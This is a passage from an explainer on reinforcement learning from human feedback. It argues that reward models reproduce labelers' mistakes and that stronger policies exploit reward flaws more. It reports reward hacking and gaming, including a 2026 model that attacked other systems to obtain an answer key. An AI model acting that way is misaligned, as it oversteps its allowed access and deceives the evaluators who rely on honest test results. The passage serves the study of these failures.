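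But that accuracy measures agreement with labelers. A reward model that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes, so a larger scorer can't replace independent evaluation. A stronger policy doesn't protect against this either. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy reached its peak quality at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with an AI judge, the larger unpenalised policy ended up less accurate than the smaller one. The 2026 model that attacked other systems to obtain an answer key was far more capable than any model from before 2022, and it needed that capability to cheat this way.

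The weakness of early language models therefore explains the trouble with optimisers, and some of the poor text, much better than it explains the trouble with rewards. Stronger models made REINFORCE practical again, but they also became better at exploiting flaws in the reward.
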